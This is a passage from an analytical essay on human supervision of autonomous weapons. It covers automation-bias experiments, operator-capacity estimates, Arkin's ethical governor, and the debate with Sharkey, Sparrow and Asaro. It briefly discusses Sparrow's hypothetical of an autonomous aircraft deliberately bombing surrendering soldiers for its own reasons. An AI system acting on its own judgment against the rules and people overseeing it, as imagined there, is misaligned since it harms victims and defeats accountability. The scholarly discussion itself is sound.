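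Satellite links made it practical to leave these judgements to people. Palmer writes that American forces in the Afghan war used a tenth of the personnel of the 1991 Gulf War but eight times the satellite bandwidth, or 80 times as much per person. Commercial companies supplied up to 80% of that bandwidth. A ground station could in principle control several drones, but the roadmap says that a shortage of frequencies often allowed only one in the air. It also found that friendly transmissions caused more lost links than the enemy did. Iraqi insurgents watched live drone video with $26 software, but they never took control of an aircraft.

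A lost link raised a problem for an armed drone. A pilot in a cockpit can make the weapons safe with a master switch, but a drone needs a substitute. Each manufacturer had written its own software for this, and the roadmap called for a common standard. The roadmap also reports that a weapons safety board was concerned about how to return the weapons to safe after a shot or when the link failed, which implies that a drone out of contact should hold its fire.

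Service culture also mattered. Palmer expected that Air Force leaders would have to overcome "stiff resistance" to autonomous aircraft within their service, and Watts had blamed a similar reluctance for the fate of LOCAAS. But culture can't be the whole explanation, because the US Navy accepted an automatic mode for Phalanx, the Army accepted one for Patriot, and Israel bought Harpy. People were often too slow to make the firing decisions for Phalanx and Patriot, and no operator guided Harpy after launch. Predator crews usually had both time and a working link, which were probably the main reasons people kept the final decision, although poor target recognition would have been a good reason by itself.

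Those conditions might not last in a war against a stronger enemy. Palmer points to China's 2007 test of an anti-satellite missile and to the spread of cheap jammers. A drone that could continue its attack without a link would be more useful in such a war. He also notes that an air force could protect a drone from hackers by deliberately cutting the link, but it could not then call off the strike.

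## Did the people supervising these systems still exercise judgement?

Predator crews decided whether to fire, and in many other systems a person could at least stop an attack. But people can have this power without really using it. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the term "positive human control" only when people reach a firing decision by thinking the problem through, rather than by going along with the system's recommendation. This test is hard to apply after a battle, because an officer who thought carefully and one who didn't may have pressed the same button. Experiments are more informative because the researchers know when the computer is wrong.

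### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a simulated flying task with a computer aid to people who did it without one. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed marked points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 of these events. For half of the students, the aid announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right.

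The aid failed on 12 events. On six, it gave no alert, and a student who missed the event as a result made an error of omission. On the other six, it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and a student who followed it made an error of commission.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them obeyed all six. On average, they guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

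Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. But the aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. They gained about 11 on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. That is a gain of 0.127 per event when the aid works and a loss of 0.516 when it fails. If *f* is the share of events on which it fails, the gains and losses balance when

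0.127(1 − *f*) = 0.516*f*.

This gives *f* = 0.2, so the aid would be worth having until it failed on about one event in five. If each error caused by a failure did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit would fall to about 2%. This may apply to an air-defence crew, since shooting down a friendly aircraft is usually much worse than reacting slowly to a harmless track. The calculation assumes that people would rely just as much on a less reliable aid, which may be too pessimistic.

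### Redirecting a Tomahawk

Students watching gauges do a very different job from officers choosing targets. Mary Cummings, an engineer at MIT, studied a military task, redirecting Tactical Tomahawk missiles in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike, and when a new target appeared, a controller would have to choose which missile to send.

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send to a new target. After about 90 minutes of training, 64 engineering students worked from printed tables that showed which missiles could reach the target and how long remained to decide. In one of each student's two trials, the tables also used symbols to rank the missiles from worst to best. Half of the students received intelligence that the ranking software could not take into account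 and that made its top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

The students decided significantly faster with a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. But they gave significantly more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (*p* = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that this doesn't establish cause and effect. The extra intelligence may have made the problem harder. They still thought the risk serious enough to leave the ranking out of their next prototype. Its software would find every missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, and the controller would choose among them without a recommendation.

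In a fuller simulation, described in Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, 42 Navy participants monitored and redirected missiles on a computer. A chat window delivered questions from a superior, which the experimenters had repeatedly told participants to treat as their lowest priority. Unexpectedly, many kept answering them while an urgent retargeting decision waited. Those who did so for more than ten seconds had lower overall scores, although the correlation was modest (−0.29) and Cummings had not planned the analysis in advance. These participants had the authority and training to decide, but they were distracted by the chat rather than too trusting of a computer.

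### Consent compared with exception

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews experiments that compared management by consent, under which the machine acts only if the operator approves, with management by exception, under which it acts unless the operator stops it. In one experiment, by Ruff and colleagues, operators supervised up to four simulated drones. Management by consent produced the best performance, the best situational awareness and the most trust in the system.

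When every action has to wait for a person's consent, an operator supervising many drones can be overloaded as approvals pile up. Cummings and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which management by exception improved operators' performance at scheduling and carrying out tasks for several drones. They still considered it dangerous in command and control, where situations are very uncertain and operators may not check what the computer proposes.

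Operators may approve proposals without checking them. In an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, simulated combat drones proposed attack plans that an operator could accept, reject or replace. The proposals were usually correct, and operators got used to accepting them automatically. With more automation, the drones attacked more objects that weren't targets. The students in Skitka's experiment also had to press the button themselves, and they still obeyed about two thirds of the wrong instructions. Requiring consent therefore protects people well against a distracted operator, but much less well against one who approves every proposal.

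### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

The Pentagon hoped that one operator would eventually control several drones. A simple formula estimates the limit. Let *N* be the time a vehicle can manage by itself before it needs help, and *I* the time a person needs to help it. The number of vehicles one person can handle is then

*N* / *I* + 1.

If a drone can fly for 400 seconds without help and each intervention takes 80 seconds, one person can handle six drones. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that this assumes an operator who notices every problem at once and never has two at the same time. They add the waiting time *W* to the time for each intervention:

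*N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1.

An average wait of 80 seconds would reduce the answer from six drones to 3.5.

An experiment measured how long drones waited for their operator's attention. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones in attacks on air defences, with three people using each of four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Participants took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a problem once they had turned to it. Problems waited in a queue for an average of 35 seconds, but went unnoticed for an average of 264 seconds. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% in the veto version and by up to 67% in the others.

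When the workload was high, users of the version that recommended schedule changes became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and took significantly longer to notice problems than users of the veto version. With only three people per version, the exact figures are unreliable. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, and the 81.5 seconds is the time people took to replan a mission, not to check a target.

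Other studies estimated that one person could control five combat drones, eight search munitions or twelve Tomahawks. These numbers are hard to compare because the person did a different amount of the work in each case. The estimate for search munitions assumed that they could detect targets and coordinate which munition should attack, which was not yet possible. One person can supervise more weapons if the weapons make more of the decisions, so a high number is not evidence of human control over each attack.

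### Why supervisors stop checking

Hawley and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in supervisory jobs. Designers install a computer because they think it can do a task better than people, then leave a person in charge to notice when it is wrong. The person therefore has to outperform the computer in exactly the cases that are difficult for it.

People are also poor at watching for rare events. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, and students who expected failures still missed many of them. A Patriot crew might wait for days before the software misclassified an aircraft, which gives its members even less reason to keep checking. They also get little practice at classifying tracks themselves, so when they need to overrule the computer, they may have lost the skill to do it or never acquired it.

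Displays can make this worse by showing a conclusion without the grounds for it. The symbol that the Tornado's attackers saw, for example, did not show how broad the criteria behind it were. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Accurate advice from a computer helped the pilots, but those given wrong advice did worse than those given none. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft rather than tell the pilot what to do.

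Experience doesn't remove the problem. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues found that experienced Navy officers periodically lost track of the situation when using the displays of the time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

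### Fifteen seconds to veto

Sometimes even an alert and skilled operator has too little time. Cummings and colleagues write that Patriot operators in 2003 had about 15 seconds to veto a shot, which is between Hawley's and the RAF's estimates for the Tornado.

Suppose several missile symbols appear at once with the same deadline, and one operator must handle them all. He takes 3 seconds to notice them. Reading the speed and height of a track takes 6 seconds, and calling a neighbouring battery about it takes another 20. These three figures are invented, but the table shows how much depends on the time available.

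| Time before the system fires | Tracks he can check on the screen alone | Tracks he can check on the screen and by a call |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 2 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 9 | 2 |

If four symbols appear and he has 15 seconds, he can check only two on the screen. If 31% of missile symbols are really friendly aircraft, as in the earlier calculation for a light attack, there is a 52% chance that at least one of the two unchecked symbols is a friendly aircraft. The system fires at both under management by exception, whereas under management by consent it fires at neither, so an average of 1.4 real missiles get through.

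The operator could also veto both without checking them. That might be the right choice if he knew a large attack was unlikely, but he would be applying a general rule rather than judging each track. Officers could have set the same rule in advance, with more time to think about it.

The speed and height on the operator's screen may not reveal a false track caused by interference, so calling a battery outside the interference's reach could give him better evidence. In this example, he has time to call only if he has a minute to decide, as the crew that fired on the Tornado may have had.

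### Can training and design restore control?

Hawley and colleagues thought people could supervise automated air defences much better than they had in 2003. The Army's board of inquiry had called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley's review recommends confusing and surprising training scenarios, immediate expert feedback, and standards that cover the whole job of fighting an air battle instead of separate tasks. More than ten years of research after the Vincennes had led the Navy to similar conclusions, and it favoured training in adaptive decisions and training whole teams together.

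Such training takes a long time. The review cites estimates that a novice needs 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity, and perhaps 10,000 hours to become a full expert. The review's recommendations are sensible, but it doesn't measure whether crews trained this way make fewer mistaken attacks.

A second experiment by Skitka tested some simpler remedies more directly. In it, 144 students did the same task, alone or in pairs. Some received the normal instructions, some were told that they must verify all of the aid's output, and some also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error. Students who learned about the bias obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 under the normal instructions. They still obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions, however, and missed just as many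 unannounced events as the others.

The other remedies, a reminder to "verify" beside each instruction and a second crew member, had no detectable effect. This is discouraging for the Army, which tried a larger team as one of its remedies after 2003. However, Skitka's second crew member also had to solve multiplication problems. A colleague whose only job was to look for mistakes might have done better.

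Holding people accountable may help if they take the responsibility seriously. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in simulated flights and found that telling them they would be accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps careful people tend to feel accountable, in which case it would be hard to get the same effect by ordering people to be accountable. The pilots also tended to remember signs of a problem that had not actually appeared. Investigators should therefore be cautious about what a crew remembers seeing on its screens before a mistaken shot.

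Changing the task is probably more promising than issuing reminders. If a display offers no ranking, as in Cummings and Guerlain's revised prototype, the controller has to compare the missiles. This is slower than using recommendations, which may be acceptable when a missile can circle for several minutes but not when an interceptor has to launch within seconds.

### Experiments since 2024

Recent experiments confirm that people defer too much to machines, including in decisions about killing. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to decide whether to treat what they saw in images as an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their judgement, which made their decisions substantially less accurate.

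In another experiment published that year, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Automation bias was highest among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to a system might therefore make some users more trusting without making them better at spotting its errors. Skitka's results suggest that the introduction should at least cover how people misuse such aids.

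Neither experiment tested trained crews on their own equipment, so the size of these effects in a real headquarters is uncertain. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, that newer systems also narrow people's judgement earlier, by filtering and ranking information before anyone sees it. They write that this has "measurable cognitive effects" but give no measurements. The mechanism is plausible, since students in the Tomahawk experiment made more errors when the ranking was wrong, even though they could see the data behind it. An officer who sees only what the software has selected would have less chance of noticing a mistake.

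## Should a machine be allowed to decide to kill?

Supervisors often defer to a machine, so a weapon that recommends attacks may behave much like one that decides on them. The difference still mattered to the engineers, officers and philosophers who argued about it between 2001 and 2009. Most of them were thinking of future machines that would choose among people and vehicles on a crowded battlefield, which no weapon of the time could do well. They disagreed about how good such machines would become and about whom to blame when one killed the wrong person. Some later critics thought it would be wrong for a machine to kill people even if it made no mistakes.

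### Adams: people will be too slow

The year after he compared networked soldiers to a swarm, Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that people would soon be unable to direct the weapons themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Coming weapons will be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct, in an environment too complex for them to follow.
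2. A force that waits for people to decide will lose to one that doesn't.
3. Armed forces will therefore hand over more and more decisions, whatever they intend now.

Adams expected people to keep making the broadest choices, such as when to fight and for what purpose, but he expected even these to be based increasingly on information from automated systems. He didn't welcome the change, but doubted that anyone could avoid it.

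The first premise is true of some engagements. A missile that will hit a ship in 83 seconds leaves little time to think. But a Predator crew could watch a house for hours, and the officers who planned the al-Mansur strike spent most of 47 minutes debating whether to attack. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* accepts that a person at the "decide" step holds the whole process to human speed, but it argues for autonomy only in a specific class of decisions. It argues that people add real value in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, noted that analysts had announced the end of human importance in war before, and judged the latest reports exaggerated as well.

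Adding operators can help against a large number of slow targets, but not against a single missile that leaves ten seconds to respond. If 100 small drones approach at 20 metres a second and a radar detects them 5 kilometres away, they arrive in 250 seconds. An operator who needs 20 seconds to approve each shot can deal with 12 of them, so nine operators could just about cover all 100, ignoring the interceptors' flight time. That many operators would be expensive, and they would probably not check each shot very carefully while approving them without a pause.

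The second premise is more plausible for a defender than for an attacker. A ship's crew has to keep pace with an incoming missile, while a force planning an attack can usually choose its own pace, unless the target is about to move. Even where people can't approve each shot, they can decide when to switch a system on, what it may fire at and for how long, as Aegis officers did with their doctrine statements. Adams's argument therefore gives good reason to expect people to approve fewer individual shots in air defence, but weak reason to expect this in the rest of war.

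A recent version of the argument avoids part of this objection. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, argued that people who work inside machine-speed systems will relieve the bottleneck by bundling decisions. One approval might then cover dozens of attacks, and a person would remain in the loop only nominally. This argument doesn't depend on anyone authorising a machine to kill, and it fits the evidence on automation bias. It does assume that designers will build the surrounding system to run at machine speed, which they could decline to do where the enemy doesn't force them.

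### Canning: let machines attack machines

The armed forces kept an operator for every armed drone or robot to prevent accidental killings, which cancelled much of the saving from using these machines in large numbers. To reduce this cost, John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men" in his 2006 briefing, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*. A machine could identify and destroy weapons by itself, but an operator would take control to attack a person deliberately, using a setting that Canning called "Dial-a-Level" of autonomy.

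Canning hoped this would save lives on both sides. The machine would warn the enemy that it was about to destroy his weapon, giving him a chance to abandon it, and might use a non-lethal device to drive him away. Canning also argued from precedent, since Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot, the CAPTOR mine and an anti-ship version of Tomahawk could attack without an operator's approval. In his terms, each of them aimed at "the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer".

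*Robot Rules of War* (2007), an article on the website Military.com, applied the rule to an insurgent with an AK-47. The robot may destroy the rifle, and if the man dies, his death counts as collateral damage. The distinction is hard to take seriously, since the rifle is less than a metre long and he is holding it against his body. Canning also undercuts it by quoting Major Craig Burton, an Air Force lawyer, who said that in many situations forces could target the gun or the person holding it and that "legally there's no difference". If the man is a fighter, a force may attack him anyway and gains nothing by aiming at his rifle. If he is a shopkeeper guarding his shop, as many Iraqis with rifles were after 2003, neither he nor the rifle is a military target. Either way, whether the attack is lawful depends on who he is, and the robot can't determine that from the rifle.

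Crewed vehicles pose another problem for Canning's rule, which would let a machine destroy a tank and kill the four people in it without an operator's permission, but would require permission to shoot one man on foot. The precedents also involve targets with people inside. A submarine that sets off a CAPTOR mine may have a hundred people aboard, and in 2003 Patriot killed three airmen after misidentifying their aircraft as missiles. A warning could save a tank's crew if they believed it and had time to climb out, but it would also reveal the machine's position, and the crew could fire on it.

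The rule works much better for missiles and drones, because nobody is inside them. There may also be a good reason to treat tanks differently from riflemen, though Canning gives a different one. Few civilians drive tanks, so recognising a tank gives software evidence that the people inside are combatants. Canning's comparison with landmines supports this reading. He pointed out that anti-tank mines had caused much less controversy than anti-personnel mines, and took this to show the importance of targeting weapons rather than the people using them. But anti-tank mines kill those people too, and part of the difference is surely that a child's footstep doesn't normally set them off.

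### Arkin: robots could behave better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wrote the 2007 report *Governing Lethal Behavior* for the US Army. The report aimed to keep a robot's lethal actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement, according to the abstract reproduced in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007). The argument rests mainly on two premises, that soldiers regularly break the laws of war and that a robot could one day break them less often. If both are true, fewer civilians would die, and engineers should try to build the robot.

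Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* relies heavily on a survey by the Army Surgeon General's office to support the first premise. The office anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in the late summer of 2006.

| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
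| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of each group admitted to mistreating noncombatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. The angriest soldiers were nearly twice as likely to do so as the calmest.

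These answers are disturbing, but the listed findings don't include a rate of unlawful shooting, which is the kind of crime Arkin's robot could commit. They include abuses such as kicking a prisoner, which an unmanned aircraft can't do. Anger also explains only part of the mistreatment. Suppose half the troops were angry and half calm, and the angry ones were exactly twice as likely to mistreat someone. If the overall rate were 10%, it would be about 13% among the angry and 7% among the calm, so calming everyone down would remove only a third of the cases. A robot has no anger, so the gain might be larger, but there would be a gain only if the robot's mistakes didn't outnumber the crimes it prevented.

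Arkin gives six reasons for the second premise. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It may eventually have better sensors than a person, and it can combine information from many sources faster. It feels no fear or anger. It need not fall into "scenario fulfillment", the habit of bending new information to fit existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the Vincennes shootdown. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes.

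The best of these reasons is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. The crew that fired on the Tornado in 2003 thought a missile was coming at them, and a battery with no crew might have waited. But a remotely piloted machine has the same advantage, because its operator isn't in danger either. Soldiers could use the better sensors too, and a camera on an ordinary vehicle could record crimes. The absence of emotion is the only advantage that clearly requires the machine to decide, and emotion does good as well as harm. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15% of soldiers had fired at the enemy. Historians have since doubted the figure, but if it is roughly right, reluctance to kill has spared many people whom a robot would have shot.

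### How the governor worked

Arkin called his safeguard an "ethical governor", after the governor of a steam engine. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out:

1. Before the mission, officers load the rules of engagement, and a person accepts responsibility for the robot's use of force. The laws of war are already in a permanent store, which can't change without two people's permission.
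2. During the mission, the robot's ordinary software detects something and proposes an attack.
3. The governor turns sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It accepts a target as identified only if the certainty exceeds a threshold that officers set beforehand.
4. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
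5. It looks for an order that requires the attack. If there is none, it blocks the attack even though nothing forbids it.
6. It estimates the damage from the most effective weapon at each possible release point. If the harm is too great for the target's importance, it tries a less powerful weapon, and blocks the attack if none is acceptable.
7. It either lets the attack proceed or reports the reason for blocking it.

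Arkin's laboratory tested a prototype of its governor on a simulated drone. In one trial, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. They were inside the kill zone, but the cemetery counted as cultural property, so the governor blocked the attack. The case resembles one from July 2006, when American officers decided not to attack a large group of suspected Taliban at what looked like a funeral.

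In another trial, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack. It relied on a table that sets the acceptable level of civilian harm for each of five levels of military importance. The table allows no harm for a target at level 1, "low" harm at level 2 and "high" harm at level 5. These values were invented for the demonstration. In a real system, the people who filled in the table would have made the moral decision weeks before the attack, without knowing which civilians would be at risk.

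A decision to kill that is set out in a table beforehand isn't necessarily worse than one made in the heat of battle. Lawyers can inspect the table and argue about it, and it stays the same even if the convoy killed someone's friend the day before. But a machine following the table can't respond to anything its writers left out, such as a convoy that has begun to turn back.

In the closing section of *Governing Lethal Behavior*, Arkin called his steps toward the governor "very preliminary" and said it was too early to tell whether they would succeed. The security expert Schneier reprinted that section in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. Communications of the ACM reported that the Army had funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, and that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system.

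### Sharkey: robots can't tell who is a civilian

The governor's logic depends on the accuracy of the statements it receives. If the software wrongly labels a farmer as a fighter, the farmer can be killed even if every later step works correctly. Arkin's team acknowledged that it was assuming accurate identification would become possible.

Noel Sharkey, the British roboticist, argued in *Automated Killers and the Computing Profession* (2007) and in later articles that a computer can tell civilians from combatants only if someone gives it a definition that its sensors can check. No such definition exists, because the laws of war define civilians largely as people who aren't combatants, and in Iraq and Afghanistan the combatants often wore ordinary clothes. He made a similar argument about proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military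 advantage. Sensors can't measure that advantage, even though software can estimate a blast radius.

Civilians usually far outnumber fighters, which strengthens the first objection. Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 people are fighters, and software labels each group correctly 95% of the time. It labels 95 fighters and 495 civilians as fighters, so about 84% of the people it labels as fighters are civilians. To reduce that share to 5% without missing more fighters, it could mislabel only about one civilian in 2,000.

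Arkin could reply that a soldier on patrol faces the same odds, and that a machine only has to do better than the soldier. A robot whose loss is acceptable could also hold its fire until someone shoots at it, which would remove most of the 495. Recognition software has improved enormously since 2007, which weakens the part of Sharkey's objection that rests on poor sensing. But it is still difficult to know what someone intends. A sharper image of a man on a roof with a phone doesn't show whether he is directing mortar fire or calling his sister.

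People don't measure military advantage either, which weakens Sharkey's point about proportionality. The American threshold of 30 expected civilian deaths in 2003 was a number in a rule, much like an entry in Arkin's table. But a person could still reconsider a strike below the threshold after learning something unexpected, and a few officers must have done so.

Arkin later wrote that he was "not averse to a ban" if robots proved unable to reduce civilian casualties. He and Sharkey therefore disagreed mainly about a question of fact that good enough tests could in principle settle.

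### Sparrow: nobody would be responsible

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, raised a problem that better software might not solve. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagined an unmanned aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned. It has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asked whom we could fairly blame for this war crime, and argued:

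1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses its own victims, nobody can fairly be held responsible for the choice.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

To defend the second premise, he considered who might be held responsible. He argued that the programmers are responsible if they were careless, but not if they warned the buyer that the machine might sometimes attack the wrong people. They also can't foresee all the choices of a machine that learns from experience, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

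The commander who ordered the mission seems a more natural person to blame. Armies already blame commanders when weapons miss, but a shell makes no decisions. The more the aircraft decides for itself, the less the commander controls the result. Sparrow thought it unfair to punish someone for a decision he neither made nor could have foreseen.

That leaves the machine itself to blame. We could switch it off or take it apart, but Sparrow doubted that this would be punishment, because punishment requires something that can suffer. If engineers built a machine that could suffer and deserve blame, destroying it would also matter morally, so there would be much less reason to send it to war in place of a soldier. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their officers' control but not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

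Writers often call this the "responsibility gap", a term that the philosopher Andreas Matthias had introduced in 2004 for machines that learn.

The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for deciding to use the weapon. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two military lawyers who opposed a ban, argue that someone always decides to deploy the machine and has to answer for doing so. Wood, a philosopher in Hamburg, argues that if people set limits on the area, time and type of target in advance, responsibility stays clear even for weapons that nobody supervises in flight. Arkin's group tried to build the reply into the software. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a "responsibility advisor" that addresses responsibility with the operator before the mission begins.

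This reply covers more than Sparrow allowed. Suppose each flight has a 1% chance of a wrongful attack, and a commander who knows this orders 200 flights. He can't foresee which flights will go wrong, but he can expect about two wrongful attacks, with an 87% chance of at least one. It seems fair to hold him responsible for running that risk, as we would hold a company responsible for selling brakes that fail once in a hundred drives.

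Sparrow could answer that running a risk is a lesser wrong than bombing people who are surrendering, so punishment for the risk leaves the crime itself without a culprit. He is right, but this also happens when people are in charge. Central Command disciplined nobody for shooting down Lieutenant White's F/A-18, although officers and soldiers had taken part at every stage. If a just war required a culprit for each wrongful death, no modern war could be just, and Sparrow's first premise would rule out far more than autonomous weapons. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that nobody should use a weapon that makes culprits much harder to find. The objection is then strongest against a machine whose behaviour even its makers can't explain, and has little force against Phalanx or Harpy, whose rules engineers could look up. Sparrow later drew this line himself in *Robots and respect*, which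 separates automatic systems such as Phalanx from machines whose behaviour leaves us guessing at their "reasons".

### Asaro: war would become too easy

The philosopher Peter Asaro asked in *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008) whether robots would affect not only how an army fights but also the decision to go to war. Leaders in a democracy have to worry about public support, which tends to fall as soldiers die. If machines take the soldiers' place, a government might start wars it would otherwise have avoided.

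The muted public reaction to NATO's drone losses over Kosovo makes the worry reasonable. But Asaro noted that the argument applies to anything that protects soldiers, including body armour and high-flying bombers, and few people think an army should give up armour to make its government more careful. Defence that risks fewer soldiers may also help a country resisting an unjust invasion. A remotely controlled robot keeps soldiers out of danger just as well as one that picks its own targets, so the argument has little relevance to who should decide to fire.

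Autonomy matters more for wars that start by accident. A sentry gun that fires across a border on its own could cause a crisis that neither government wanted, a possibility Asaro also considered. The governments could agree to treat the shots as a malfunction, but each would have to believe that the other was telling the truth.

### Would a perfect machine still do wrong?

If years of honest tests showed that a machine killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, Sharkey's main objection would no longer hold, and Arkin would have been right. Sparrow's 2007 argument would still apply, because it concerns who is responsible for the rare mistakes that remain. If the machine made no mistakes, there would be no crimes to answer for, and a critic would need some other reason to call the killing wrong.

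Some critics argue that it is wrong in itself for machines to pick targets and start an attack. *Terminating the Terminator*, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, calls this *mala in se* because machines lack discrimination, empathy and proportional judgement, and can't be held responsible. Lack of discrimination would be a reason only while it lasted, so it doesn't show that the act is wrong in itself. Lack of empathy is a better candidate, but that objection also applies to artillery shells.

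Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted domains is stronger than critics had admitted, but argues that even in war we owe our enemies a kind of respect. On this view, a person who shoots at someone must at least recognise him as a human being who has made himself a target, and a machine can't recognise anyone in that sense.

Sparrow himself raises a difficulty with this argument. If the robot does the killing, something that can't respect anyone has killed a person. But if the robot is only a tool, the people who sent it did the killing, as gunners do when they shell soldiers they never see. Whether their choice of tool is disrespectful then depends largely on convention, as does what counts as an insult to the dead. Sparrow still thinks this justifies a prohibition. He may be right, since conventions about what is shameful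 in war have protected many people. But conventions can change, and soldiers who grow up with such weapons may not find them insulting.

The responsibility and dignity arguments both depend on whether we regard the machine as a tool or as the one that decides. Anyone who regards it as a tool will look for responsibility among its users and see little new in the manner of death. Both arguments become more troubling the more we think of the machine as making the decision. Calling a weapon "autonomous" tends to push people towards that view, even when its software consists of a few rules about heat and speed.

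### The argument in 2026

Military writers have since moved most of the dispute away from the moment of firing. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux thinks the Pentagon should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and instead train and certify the people who use the weapons, define what a commander must do before launching one, restrict the weapons to certain targets and situations, and investigate when something goes wrong.

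In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, reaches a similar view from a legal perspective. He wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase "human in the loop". He argues that whether a person is in the loop depends on where one draws it, and that the phrase sets no standard for how good the person's involvement must be. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. He also argues that the phrase encourages officials to add a person at the end of a process and ignore the people who shaped it earlier. He would replace it with "meaningful human control", exercised at several stages of a weapon's development and use.

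Both are right that the earlier decisions matter, as the criteria Patriot's designers chose for identifying anti-radiation missiles showed in 2003. But Deveraux's claim that people are "always in control" defines control too broadly. A navy that laid a CAPTOR mine in March controlled where it went and what sounds would trigger it, but in June it could not have stopped the mine from attacking a particular submarine. A policy that counts this as control does not distinguish it from a case in which an officer can call off the attack. DiNapoli's standard at least allows that control may be too weak to be meaningful, and he offers a baseline test for deciding when it is.

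Several of the older arguments recur here. Deveraux treats defence against incoming missiles as a generally accepted necessity, separate from other uses of autonomous weapons. This is roughly the part of Canning's proposal that worked best and the part of Adams's prediction that came true. DiNapoli quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said in 2024 that he no longer thought a person could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. War on the Rocks, an online military journal, lists safety, precision, responsibility and dignity as the usual reasons for human control, but expresses doubt that such control is the cure-all its supporters claim. Arkin and Sharkey argued about safety and precision, and Sparrow wrote about responsibility and dignity.

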